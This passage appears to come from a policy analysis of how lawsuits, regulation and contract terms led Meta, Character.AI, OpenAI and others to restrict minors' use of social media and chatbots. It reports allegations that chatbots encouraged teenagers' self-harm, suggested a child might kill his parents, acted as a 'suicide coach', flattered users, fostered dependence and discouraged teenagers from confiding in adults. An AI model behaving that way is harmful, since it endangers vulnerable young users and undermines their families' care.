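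An example with invented numbers shows the reason for such a clause. Suppose a boy spends three hours a day on Instagram and one on TikTok. If only Instagram cuts him off after an hour, he might spend an hour and a half of the freed time on TikTok. Meta would lose two hours of his attention, but his total would fall only from four hours to three and a half. If both apps cut him off after an hour, his total would fall to two hours and neither company would gain from the other's limit.

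A company that restricts teenagers when its competitors don't therefore loses more and protects teenagers less than it would if its competitors did the same. The studies of displaced users examine to what extent teenagers actually move to other apps.

Gioino (2026), in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, contrasts the clause with the settlement that American tobacco companies signed in 1998. The tobacco companies' payments fall if they lose market share to companies that never signed, whereas Meta withholds money until its rivals join. In both cases, a company that signed pays less while competitors stay outside. The main difference is that Meta gets its discount even if no teenager leaves.

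The states wanted a way to put pressure on the other platforms, and Meta wanted a smaller guaranteed payment, so the $5 billion is not good evidence of what Meta expected to lose by acting alone. If its rivals never accept the terms, Meta's public call for them to join will have cost it nothing.

Matching limits could even help Meta. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers reported spending an average of 1.9 hours a day on YouTube, 1.5 on TikTok and 0.9 on Instagram. A one-hour limit would therefore be below average use of YouTube and TikTok but not of Instagram, though Instagram's heavy users would lose time too. These figures give some support to critics who, Calvert reports, called the deal "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that a company used a lawsuit to shape rules for its competitors.

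The parties also included a clause on new apps. Even if all three rivals joined, the condition could lapse if a new app of a similar kind attracted at least 5 million teenage users who spent at least 30 minutes a day on it, for four months in a row. The United States has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17, so if the threshold counts American users, an app would need nearly a quarter of them. The clause probably doesn't cover companion chatbots, because they don't work like Instagram or TikTok, even though they compete for teenagers' time.

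The condition is weak because each rival gains teenagers' time while Meta's limits apply and its own don't, and one refusal keeps the stricter limits from taking effect. A rival would join only if it expected state lawsuits to cost more than $5.3 billion plus the value of the teenage use it would lose. Calvert thinks some rivals might take the offer as an "off-ramp" from litigation, but notes that they may refuse.

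### Why Meta kept its teenage users

Meta agreed to a restricted version for teenagers rather than raising its minimum age to 18 in the United States. It also promised to find and remove children under 13, whom its rules already barred. The minimum age of 13 follows COPPA, so their exclusion has more to do with a privacy law than with fear of injury suits.

Revenue from teenagers partly explains the choice. Researchers at Harvard's school of public health estimated that Instagram earned about $4 billion from American users aged 13 to 17 in 2022. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in the K.G.M. trial that teenagers bring in less than 1 percent of revenue. One percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $200.97 billion (Fortune, 2026) would be about $2 billion. At $4.2 million per case, Meta would have to lose about 950 cases like K.G.M.'s every year to use up the higher figure, or about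 480 to use up the lower one. Fewer losses would wipe out the profit, because these figures are revenue.

Teenagers are also worth more to Meta than the advertising revenue they bring in now. They become adult users, and when a teenager leaves, their friends have less reason to open Instagram. The developer of a free chatbot has less reason to keep teenagers, since losing them doesn't make the chatbot worse for anyone else.

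Meta would owe the guaranteed payments, about $1.2 billion a year, even if it stopped serving teenagers, because they settle claims about the past. They therefore affect its decision about whether to keep teenagers less than their size suggests. That decision depends mainly on the cost of future claims, the cost of the new systems and the advertising lost to the time limits. The settlement lowers the risk of further suits by the states that signed it, provided that Meta complies.

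Meta also had good reason to settle regardless of its plans for teenagers. The states' lawyers had indicated they would seek about $200 billion. If Meta thought it would owe that much after losing, settling for a guaranteed $11.7 billion made financial sense if the chance of losing exceeded about 6 percent, leaving aside the cost of the product changes. An appeals court might have reduced or overturned penalties of that size, which would raise the percentage.

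### What rivals did

Meta's rivals also restricted American teenagers without banning them. In 2023, TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of one hour a day, but they could enter a passcode to continue. According to internal documents that became public in Kentucky's suit against the company, the limit reduced their use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Meta's limit is stricter because only a parent can lift it. In 2025, YouTube began using software to estimate which American users were under 18, so that it could apply its teenage settings to minors who had claimed to be adults.

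TikTok and Snap paid to avoid the K.G.M. trial, while YouTube went through with it and appealed the verdict. Neither TikTok nor YouTube answered Fortune's questions about Meta's proposal in August. Connecticut's attorney general warned all three companies that they were next, and Texas's case against TikTok was due to go to trial in the autumn.

State law could also bring rivals closer to Meta's terms. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compares the settlement with the rules under New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which restrict personalised feeds and overnight notifications for minors. But the law has no daily time limit, so it wouldn't meet the settlement's condition on its own.

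Large platforms have excluded teenagers where the law required it. Australia has barred under-16s from the main social media platforms since December 2025, and Meta closed about 550,000 accounts there within weeks. The contrast with the United States suggests that the legal ban caused the exclusion in Australia, and that lawsuits alone had not led Meta to go that far in its home country.

### How much of this is tort

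Of the three American outcomes in 2026, only K.G.M.'s verdict came from a tort suit by an injured person. New Mexico's penalties and the national settlement rest mainly on consumer protection and privacy statutes. New Mexico's public nuisance claim is closer to tort, but the state brought it, and the money goes into a fund to reduce harm to young people, not to individual victims.

The difference between state and family lawsuits limits what the settlement can show about tort liability. A state can seek a penalty for every violation, so its claims can reach sums that one family's suit can't. A state also negotiates for changes to the product, while a family's lawyer usually negotiates for money. Companies can also agree to limits that a court might not have been able to impose. The settlement includes default time limits and night-time blocks, although Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that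 private plaintiffs couldn't base design claims on the lack of either.

Tort suits could still have contributed to the settlement, since they were before the same federal judge as the states' case and made many of the same allegations about Meta's design. But the K.G.M. verdict can't have started the negotiations. According to the parties' joint motion, settlement talks had lasted more than two years by August 2026, so they began before Meta launched Teen Accounts in September 2024 and well before either jury reached a verdict. Meta may have introduced Teen Accounts partly to improve its position in those talks, though Congress was also considering a bill on children's online safety at the time.

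The settlement still allows individuals and school districts to sue Meta, though they can't sue to enforce the settlement itself. It also expressly avoids setting a standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions. Meta kept its teenage users while thousands of tort claims over them remained open. For a company with Meta's revenue from teenagers, the tort risk visible in 2026 was not enough to make excluding them worthwhile.

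A smaller company, or one that earns little from each teenager, could draw a different conclusion from the same verdicts. It would also have less time to decide than Meta had. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not get five to seven years to work out how to treat children and teenagers.

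## What AI companies changed for minors after being sued

Character Technologies and OpenAI both faced suits from parents whose teenage children had killed themselves after long conversations with a chatbot. Character Technologies closed open-ended chat, the main feature of its app Character.AI, to everyone under 18. OpenAI kept its teenage users and built a restricted version of ChatGPT for them. Regulators, legislators and journalists were also pressing both companies during the same months.

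| Date | Suits and other pressure | Change for minors |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sewell Setzer's mother sues Character Technologies and Google | Character.AI announces limits on sexual dialogue |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue over Character.AI | Character.AI promises a separate model for teenagers |
| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls |
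| September 2025 | A federal regulator questions seven companies, and Disney threatens Character.AI | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October and November 2025 | Two senators propose barring minors from AI companions | Character.AI phases out open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Families settle with Character Technologies and Google, and Kentucky sues Character Technologies | OpenAI starts predicting users' ages |
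| June to August 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI | New York bans 12 kinds of chatbot feature for minors from January 2027 |

### Character.AI's path to a ban

On the day Setzer's mother filed the first suit, Character.AI announced measures to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters (eWeek, *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*). A company can't design such measures in a day, so it had either planned them already or knew that a suit was coming. The Texas suit concerned children aged 11 and 17. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports the families' claim that a chatbot encouraged one child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

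Over the next year Character.AI gave parents a monitoring tool, filtered the characters that minors could reach, restricted romantic dialogue and told users how long they had spent on the app. Use by under-18s fell noticeably over the same period, according to Dataconomy's *Character AI is closing the door on under 18 users* (2025). On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would ban under-18s from chat. It first limited them to two hours a day, then ended their access to chat by 25 November. They could still make videos, stories and images and reread old chats.

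In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company cited the views of safety experts and parents, as well as news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It didn't give the lawsuits as a reason, but a company defending several suits has good reason not to say that they prompted a change.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection regulator, had ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies and OpenAI, to explain how their chatbots affect children. The FTC can issue such orders without suspecting wrongdoing. Later that month Disney sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop using Disney characters. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that the letter cited research by two advocacy groups that had found sexual exploitation by the chatbots,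 and that Disney's main worry was lasting damage to its brand. On 28 October, the day before Character.AI's announcement, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed their bill on AI companions.

The ban also applied in countries where no family had sued. Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists the same cut-off date for Australian users. American tort law gave the company no direct reason to turn away teenagers there, though a single worldwide rule is simpler to run.

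In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed in principle to settle with families from several states, including Colorado, Texas and New York. The families had claimed negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability. The companies admitted no liability and disclosed no terms, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. It made sense to impose the ban on chats with teenagers before settling, because a company that settles old claims while still offering those chats is likely to face new ones.

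The ban didn't protect the company from suits over its earlier conduct. The Kentucky Attorney General sued the same month, alleging that the company had designed characters to entice children. Some of the characters came from shows for very young viewers, such as *Paw Patrol* and *Bluey*.

### How much the lawsuits cost Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, so its finances are partly public. It told the court that high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" had contributed to its failure to generate enough cash (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company also described the business as unsustainable even without its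 legal problems (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

Bot Mutiny, citing figures that Koebler's outlet took from the chief executive's declaration, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. The company had 20 million users, so computing cost about 50 cents per user per month and revenue was at most 27 cents. Minors made up about a tenth of users. If their computing use and revenue were typical, these 2 million users cost $1 million a month and brought in at most $530,000.

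Dropping minors would therefore have saved money even if nobody could sue. But part of the computing bill was probably for developing models, which would make each user cheaper to serve than these figures suggest. The same arithmetic applies to the 18 million adults, whom the company kept. Low revenue made it cheap to drop a group of users, but the company must have chosen minors for a reason specific to them.

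Lawsuits are an obvious possible explanation for Character.AI's changes because the company was so small. The $4.2 million that a jury ordered Meta to pay in the K.G.M. case would have used up about four-fifths of Character.AI's revenue in its best month. But Shavell's model implies that a judgment-proof firm, one that can't pay the full damages it owes, has less reason to turn away risky users.

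The most likely explanation is that Character Technologies, unlike the judgment-proof firm in the model, needed new investors or a buyer, who would consider future claims as well as current cash. Regulators can also order a company to change or close its product, however little money it has.

The sale suggests how much buyers care about such claims. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to the technology of Character.AI, which investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) cites a Wired report that Disney had asked the company to file for bankruptcy so that it could get the technology without the lawsuits. In a bankruptcy sale, a buyer can usually take the assets it wants and leave most claims with the old company. Bot Mutiny reports that dozens of state attorneys general responded by telling the court that any sale must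 deal with child safety, age checks and privacy.

### OpenAI after the Raine suit

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, saying ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI has denied that its product was responsible. On the day of the suit, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and promised parental controls, which it launched on 29 September.

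OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link to a teenager's account, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off features such as voice and image generation. OpenAI alerts the parent in a limited set of dangerous situations, but parents can't read the chats. The controls came out five weeks after the suit, so OpenAI had probably started building them before it. But the suit had asked the court to order both parental controls and age verification, and on 16 September OpenAI also announced age prediction, a weaker form of age verification.

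*Inside Character AI and OpenAI's policy changes* points to a commercial reason for sorting users by age. It reports that in late 2025 OpenAI reaffirmed a plan to let adults generate erotic content, which it could hardly do without some way of keeping minors out.

ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August 2026. OpenAI says it aims to help teenagers learn and think critically, with protections suited to their age (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It steers a student who seems to want a shortcut on an assignment towards guided practice, and it reminds users to take breaks. It is meant to avoid using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. Parents can also receive alerts related to eating disorders.

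OpenAI's post doesn't mention lawsuits. The launch was on the day the states' trial against Meta began, but the start of the school year is a simpler explanation for the date.

Outside tests have found weaknesses in ChatGPT's protections for teenagers. In November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute tested the earlier parental controls with a simulated teenage account and found weak age checks, delays before settings took effect and exposure to risky content, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, rated the new version an "unacceptable risk". It found that ChatGPT didn't reliably direct teenagers to a hotline or a professional in conversations about suicide and disordered eating, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). A restricted version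 therefore reduces a developer's expected liability cost only as far as its safeguards work. It also creates a record that the developer knew which users were minors.

### How age prediction works

OpenAI puts users who give an age between 13 and 17 in the teenage version. For everyone else, it relies on software that estimates age from signals such as general conversation topics, time of day, usage patterns and how long the account has existed. A user who asks for help with algebra homework at four in the afternoon looks younger than one who asks about mortgage rates at ten in the morning, but either could be a teenager or an adult.

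A system that estimates users' ages can't be certain, so the company has to decide how much evidence it needs before treating someone as a minor. OpenAI said in September 2025 that when it wasn't confident of a user's age, it would default to the under-18 version and let adults prove their age. Adults misclassified as minors can do this with a selfie or an identity document.

Character.AI checks users' ages in stages. It first estimated age partly from the types of characters a user chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. TechBriefly's *Character AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025) reports that the company planned to combine its own tool with outside services, such as the identity-checking company Persona, and to ask for a face scan or a government document if a user's age was still in doubt.

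OpenAI admits that its system makes mistakes, but it gave no error rate when it launched the teenage version. The following example uses invented numbers to show how liability affects the system. Suppose a service has 900,000 adults and 100,000 minors. Each adult wrongly put in the teenage version costs the service $1 in lost business. Each minor left in the adult version costs it nothing, $2 or $20 in expected liability, depending on the law.

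| Evidence needed to treat a user as a minor | Minors left in the adult version | Adults put in the teenage version | Total cost, no liability | Total cost, $2 per missed minor | Total cost, $20 per missed minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30,000 | 18,000 | $18,000 | $78,000 | $618,000 |
| Moderate | 10,000 | 45,000 | $45,000 | $65,000 | $245,000 |
| Weak | 3,000 | 135,000 | $135,000 | $141,000 | $195,000 |

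With no liability, the company does best by requiring strong evidence that a user is a minor before moving them to the teenage version, which leaves 30,000 minors in the adult version. With liability of $2, it prefers moderate evidence. At $20 it accepts weak evidence, and most users of the teenage version are then adults. Liability for harm to minors can therefore give many adults a more limited product, even though the company did not intend to restrict them.

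ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If nine in ten were adults, each percentage point of error in classifying them would have put 7.2 million adults in the version for minors.

An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can prove his age if the teenage version annoys him, but a fifteen-year-old mistaken for an adult has no reason to report the error. Minors treated as adults will therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors, and these are the errors most likely to lead to lawsuits.

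### Failing to check age as a tort

Lawrence, Frischmann and Sholkoff (2025), in *Tort Liability for Failure to Age Gate*, propose holding a company liable to an injured minor if it took no reasonable steps to keep minors out of its app or to apply suitable rules to them, such as private default settings or genuine parental consent. They count any rule triggered by a user's age as an age gate, so the term covers both ChatGPT for Teens and Character.AI's ban.

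The main analogy is a swimming pool. If a child wanders in from the street and drowns, the owner may be liable for not fencing the pool, even though the child was trespassing. Under this doctrine, called attractive nuisance, the family must show that the owner knew children were likely to come in and that the pool posed an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. The family must also show that the child didn't understand the danger, that removing the danger would have been a slight burden compared with the risk, and that the owner failed to take reasonable care.

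A chatbot meets some of these conditions more clearly than others. A developer with millions of users knows that some are children, and a fourteen-year-old may well not realise that a sympathetic character could make his despair worse. The size of the risk is much more open to dispute. Another difficulty is that courts have applied the doctrine to man-made physical things such as pools and trampolines, but generally not to animals. Lawrence and colleagues respond that judges have extended other torts protecting physical property to computers, such as when a federal court in Ohio treated bulk email as interference with a company's equipment.

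They suggest several other routes to the same result. A court could treat the app as a product with a missing safety feature, as the *Garcia* court was willing to do, or as a place whose operator owes visitors reasonable care. The plaintiffs in *Rodriguez v. Meta Platforms*, a suit over the suicide of an eleven-year-old, relied on both theories and on attractive nuisance.

Like other design claims, this one largely avoids Section 230, which helps plaintiffs. Free-speech defences are also weaker, because a company whose own terms bar minors can hardly argue that letting them in was a form of expression.

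A ban on under-18s that a company doesn't enforce could hurt it more in court than having no age limit, because a plaintiff can use the ban as evidence that the company knew of the danger. OpenAI and Character.AI had both allowed users from the age of 13, so the claim against them would be that they failed to treat teenagers differently from adults.

A family would still have to prove causation, which depends on how well age checks work. If a reasonable check would have stopped nine in ten minors, a family can usually show that it would probably have stopped their child, but the typical family can't if it would have stopped only four in ten. As age checks improve, companies therefore take on more legal risk by not using them. Lawrence and colleagues add that legal pressure to use age checks encourages companies to develop better and cheaper ones.

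Their argument that age gates leave innovation largely unharmed is harder to assess. They note that shops, casinos and bars routinely check ages, and that a trusted third party could confirm a user's age to an app without revealing who the user is. They accept that determined minors will evade any check and that checks raise privacy risks. But a bar's age check keeps a seventeen-year-old from something she can't legally have, while a chatbot's might also keep her from getting help with chemistry.

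The theory also doesn't help adults. Another suit against OpenAI concerns a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families who sued Character.AI, told Nolan that the ban left in place the design features that also foster emotional dependence in users over 18.

### State suits and chatbot laws

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, before ChatGPT for Teens existed, and eight more states sued in October, two months after its launch. Offering a restricted version evidently doesn't end lawsuits, partly because states can sue over what happened before the launch. But OpenAI used the teen version in its defence, replying that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack.

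Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that the eight states rely on consumer protection statutes and also allege a public nuisance. They say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, which won users' trust and made dangerous advice more persuasive. Arizona adds that the chatbot sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in parents, friends or the authorities. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works.

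Some of the claims could require conflicting changes from OpenAI. The states object to its collection of children's data but also say that it did too little to find out which users were children, and a mother filed a proposed class action over children's data the day before, as Bernard and Hendrix report. If OpenAI analyses conversations more closely to estimate age, it has to process more of what children write.

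New laws leave the companies less choice. California adopted its first law on companion chatbots in October 2025, about two weeks before Character.AI announced its ban. In September 2026 it went further, requiring developers to assess the risks to children, show how they had tried to remove those risks, and undergo an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

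New York's governor signed a different kind of law on 28 October 2026, which forbids 12 kinds of feature in companion chatbots when they talk to someone under 18. A chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions or has a relationship with the child, use flattery, or encourage secrecy. Providers must use several methods of age assurance, at least one of which doesn't require a government document, and delete the age data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

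Penalties in New York run up to $25,000 per violation. At the maximum, 15,000 violations would cost as much as the New Mexico jury's penalties against Meta. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that the definitions are broad and that it is unclear where ordinary conversation ends and forbidden behaviour begins. A provider that can't tell whether it complies may decide that refusing minors altogether is the safest way to avoid penalties.

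New York's statute will require age checks from January 2027, so a check introduced there from then on will be poor evidence of the effect of tort liability. The changes OpenAI and Character.AI made in 2025 are better evidence, although California's first law and the FTC's questions make it harder to attribute them to tort liability.

### Companies that families had not sued

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has limited its consumer service to adults since it opened to the public in 2023, before any family had sued a chatbot developer over a child's death. It disables the accounts of users who say they are under 18, and in December 2025 it said it was also developing software to detect subtler signs of age. Its rule shows that a developer can exclude minors without having been sued, though the risk of a suit may still have influenced the decision.

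The risk of being sued explains Google's decisions less well. Setzer's mother named Google as a defendant in October 2024, yet Google kept serving teenagers and in 2025 opened its own chatbot, Gemini, to children under 13 whose parents managed their accounts. The suit concerned Character.AI, not Gemini, but Google's lawyers would have learned from it what a family might claim.

Meta restricted minors' access to its AI characters mainly because of pressure from the press and the states. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta called the examples inaccurate and said it had removed them. In October it announced that parents would be able to block their children from chatting with its AI characters. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it paused teenagers' access to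 the characters, but they could still use its general assistant.

In July 2025, xAI added a flirtatious animated companion to its chatbot, Grok, although the company's terms allowed users as young as 13 with a parent's permission. The FTC questioned xAI and OpenAI that September. OpenAI launched parental controls within weeks, but xAI seems to have announced nothing comparable that autumn.

The contrast between OpenAI and xAI is the best evidence here that private suits matter, since the FTC sent both companies the same questions but only OpenAI was sued by a grieving family. However, this compares only two companies, which have very different managers, and OpenAI had far more users for journalists and parents to worry about. The Raine suit probably at least sped up OpenAI's changes, because OpenAI promised parental controls the day the suit was filed and what it then built matched the suit's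 demands.

Liability explains less of Character.AI's decision to ban teenagers from chat. The company responded to its first suits with filters and parental tools, kept its teenage users for another year, and banned them only after regulators, senators and Disney had also put pressure on it. The suits were probably necessary, because they publicised the deaths that prompted much of the other pressure. But the evidence doesn't show that expected damages alone would have led to a ban.

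### Why one company excluded teenagers and the other didn't

Company size is one possible explanation. If a safe teenage version cost a hypothetical $20 million a year to build and maintain, a company with 2 million minors would pay $10 for each. OpenAI would pay 50 cents if a twentieth of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were minors. This fixed-cost effect from the economic models favours OpenAI. But Character.AI had already paid for a teenage version, with its own model and filters, and still ended open-ended chat for teenagers, so the cost of building one can't have been the whole problem.

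Current revenue doesn't explain the difference between Character.AI and OpenAI either. Character.AI earned little from minors, and OpenAI doesn't seem to earn much from them. When OpenAI announced advertising in January 2026, it said it wouldn't show ads to users it believed to be under 18. Meta's teenage users, by contrast, bring in billions of dollars, which helps explain why it accepted limits on them rather than a ban. OpenAI's reason for keeping teenagers is more likely to be future revenue, since a student who learns to work with ChatGPT at 15 may subscribe at 20. Character.AI was losing millions of dollars a month and could hardly afford to wait five years.

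The type of product explains more of the difference between Character.AI and OpenAI. Most of the danger the families described came from emotional attachment to a character, which was what Character.AI sold. A version that never used romantic language, never implied that it had feelings and discouraged dependence would have had little left to offer. OpenAI could remove the same things from ChatGPT and still help with homework. Similarly, the ban on simulated friendship in New York's law covers much of what a companion app does but only part of what a general assistant does.

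Meta allows a better test because it offered teenagers both AI characters and an assistant. It withdrew the characters and kept the assistant. Size and wealth can't explain that choice, since both products belonged to the same company, with the same lawyers and the same attorneys general suing it.

Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern, because Claude is a general assistant and could help a fifteen-year-old with algebra as well as ChatGPT could. But Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, so it gives up little by refusing teenagers and saves the cost of building a version for them. It allows some business customers to offer Claude to minors in their own products if they add safeguards.

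## Contracts, company filings and insurance in the business market for AI

Anthropic won't let a sixteen-year-old open a Claude account, but it will license Claude to her school. The school can take on duties that a teenager with a free account could not. Anthropic's contract for schools, for instance, requires the school to judge whether Claude's answers suit its purposes and to tell its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

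### What consumers and businesses sign

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals who use ChatGPT outside Europe. OpenAI provides the service "as is" and limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240. Users must take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. They also give up jury trials and class actions.

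Business customers sign a different agreement. In the version OpenAI published in May 2025, each side's liability to the other is capped at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities. OpenAI promises to cover customers if someone claims that its service infringes intellectual property, such as a copyright, and customers promise to cover OpenAI against any claim related to their own applications.

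Suppose a health start-up pays OpenAI $60,000 a year and builds a symptom checker on its model. If a fault in the model costs the start-up $1 million in lost business, it can normally recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. If a family sues OpenAI over the symptom checker and wins $5 million, the start-up owes OpenAI the full amount plus legal fees.

Anthropic and Google, the other two large developers, use similar terms but differ somewhat in which users they accept. Their entries describe terms in force in 2025.

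| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age for consumers | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | 18 | 13, or younger on an account a parent manages |
| Most it will pay a consumer | $100 or 12 months' fees | $100 or 6 months' fees | $200 or 12 months' fees |
| Where consumers bring disputes | Arbitration | Court | Court |
| Most it will pay a business, with exceptions | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
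| Minors in customers' products | Allowed with a parent's consent | Allowed with added safeguards | Forbidden for apps that minors are likely to use |
| Medical advice in customers' products | A licensed professional must be involved | A professional must review advice given to consumers | Forbidden |

Google's terms for outside developers most closely resemble the foreclosure that implant makers faced. Google offers its own chatbot, Gemini, to teenagers, but its terms bar a start-up from using the same models to build a study app for them. Liability could explain the rule, because Google controls the safeguards in Gemini but not those in a start-up's app. But the rule also keeps rivals out of a market that Google serves itself, and it lowers the risk that a customer will break children's privacy law in an app that runs on Google's computers.

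All three companies promise to defend business customers against copyright claims, but none offers the same protection against injury claims in its standard terms. A copyright claim usually arises from the data the developer used to train its model, so the developer can judge that risk better than any customer. The risk of injury depends partly on what the customer builds.

OpenAI's standard agreement doesn't sort business customers by wealth, contrary to what the economic models predicted developers would do. Customers can accept it by clicking a button, and its indemnity clause doesn't require them to buy insurance or show that they could pay. Many suppliers of implant materials required both in the 1990s. OpenAI may expect few indemnity claims, or it may have decided that checking thousands of small customers would cost more than it saved. Its negotiated contracts with larger customers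 may be stricter.

### What an injured person can still claim

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT had drafted a stream of baseless court papers for a woman trying to reopen a disability claim she had already settled, and that the insurer had to answer them. The insurer had not agreed to whatever terms the woman accepted when she opened her account.

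Users who accept the terms still keep much of their right to sue over injuries. OpenAI's terms apply their limits only as far as the law permits, and the law permits weaker limits on claims for bodily harm than for lost money. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every American state, presumes that limiting damages for injuries from consumer products is unconscionable, but makes no such presumption for commercial losses. The code covers goods, so whether it applies to chatbots depends on the unsettled question of whether a chatbot is a product. European law also lets courts strike out terms that exclude a seller's liability for a consumer's death or injury. Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from the position of a consumer in the European Union and raised concerns about how they treat responsibility, liability and users' rights.

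Arbitration clauses also have limits, and they protect developers least against the suits that worry them most, those brought by parents of teenagers who died. In most states a minor can cancel a contract. In California, courts have generally held that relatives who sue over a death bring their own claim, so the dead person's agreement to arbitrate doesn't bind them.

The terms can still help a developer in court as evidence. In November 2025, OpenAI answered the suit over Adam Raine's death by arguing that he had broken its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and getting around its safeguards. It also cited the clause in which users agree not to rely on its output as their only source of truth. A jury might partly blame the user for this, or it might ask why a company that knew teenagers were breaking the rules didn't enforce them.

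The terms protect developers best against claims from many people who each lose a small amount. Suppose a faulty answer about a tax form costs a million subscribers $30 each. In a class action, OpenAI could owe $30 million. If each subscriber must go to arbitration alone, very few will do it for $30. Contracts therefore remove much of the liability cost of serving ordinary adults but leave most of the cost of serving users who may suffer serious injuries, which gives developers more reason to treat the two groups differently.

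### Medical and legal advice

OpenAI's consumer terms tell users not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. They also forbid using output about a person to make medical, legal or financial decisions that affect that person. Read literally, the clause would stop parents from using ChatGPT to decide whether to take a feverish child to hospital, which many of them do.

In October 2025 OpenAI consolidated its usage policies, which barred tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. News sites reported that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's behaviour hadn't changed, and the chatbot continued to answer them. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and ask about test results. It said the service was not for diagnosis or treatment.

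OpenAI has made its contract more cautious about health while moving its product further into health, as one would expect if it thinks disclaimers are easy to add and health questions are valuable. But a court judging whether the warning was adequate would probably consider the marketing as well as the terms, and inviting users to upload their blood tests makes it harder to argue that they shouldn't have relied on the answers.

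AI developers' business terms allow some professional uses that the developers discourage among consumers. Anthropic changed its usage policy in 2025 so that its extra requirements for high-risk subjects, including health and law, apply when Claude's output reaches consumers but not when one business supplies another. A law firm can therefore use Claude to draft advice under its ordinary procedures, but a company that offers legal advice directly to the public must have a qualified person review the advice. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, by Almazora (2026), describes Anthropic's further move into software for financial advisers, who have their own licences and usually their own insurance.

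Some of these limits come from statute. HIPAA, a US health privacy law, covers patient records, so OpenAI's business agreement forbids customers to process them unless they sign a special addendum. This rule would exist even if patients couldn't sue. OpenAI forbids outside developers' apps from handling patient records or payment card data at all. A hospital that signs the addendum can therefore build a tool that reads patients' records, but a small app developer can't.

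Press coverage has also changed health products. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results had given misleading medical information, including about the normal range for liver tests. Google then removed the summaries for some of those searches.

### Therapy apps that closed or left a state

The best-known closures of consumer therapy apps have explanations other than liability, even though one would expect liability to drive companies out of a market whose users are often distressed and pay little.

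Woebot, an app that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, shut down in June 2025 after about 1.5 million people had used it. Its founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration. Woebot mostly used scripted replies, and she said the agency hadn't worked out how to assess products built on language models. General-purpose chatbots, which make no claim to treat anything, do not need this authorisation, so the burden fell mostly on a company that openly called its product health care.

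The makers of another app, Ash, stopped offering it in Illinois after the state passed a law in August 2025 that fines companies up to $10,000 per violation for offering therapy through AI. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administration and, with the patient's consent, some supporting tasks. Ash stayed available in most other states, where there was no such law but users had much the same right to sue.

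The Illinois law also shows that a legislature can shift AI from consumers to professionals without relying on tort liability. After it took effect, an Illinois company could still sell AI software to therapists but could not sell AI therapy to patients.

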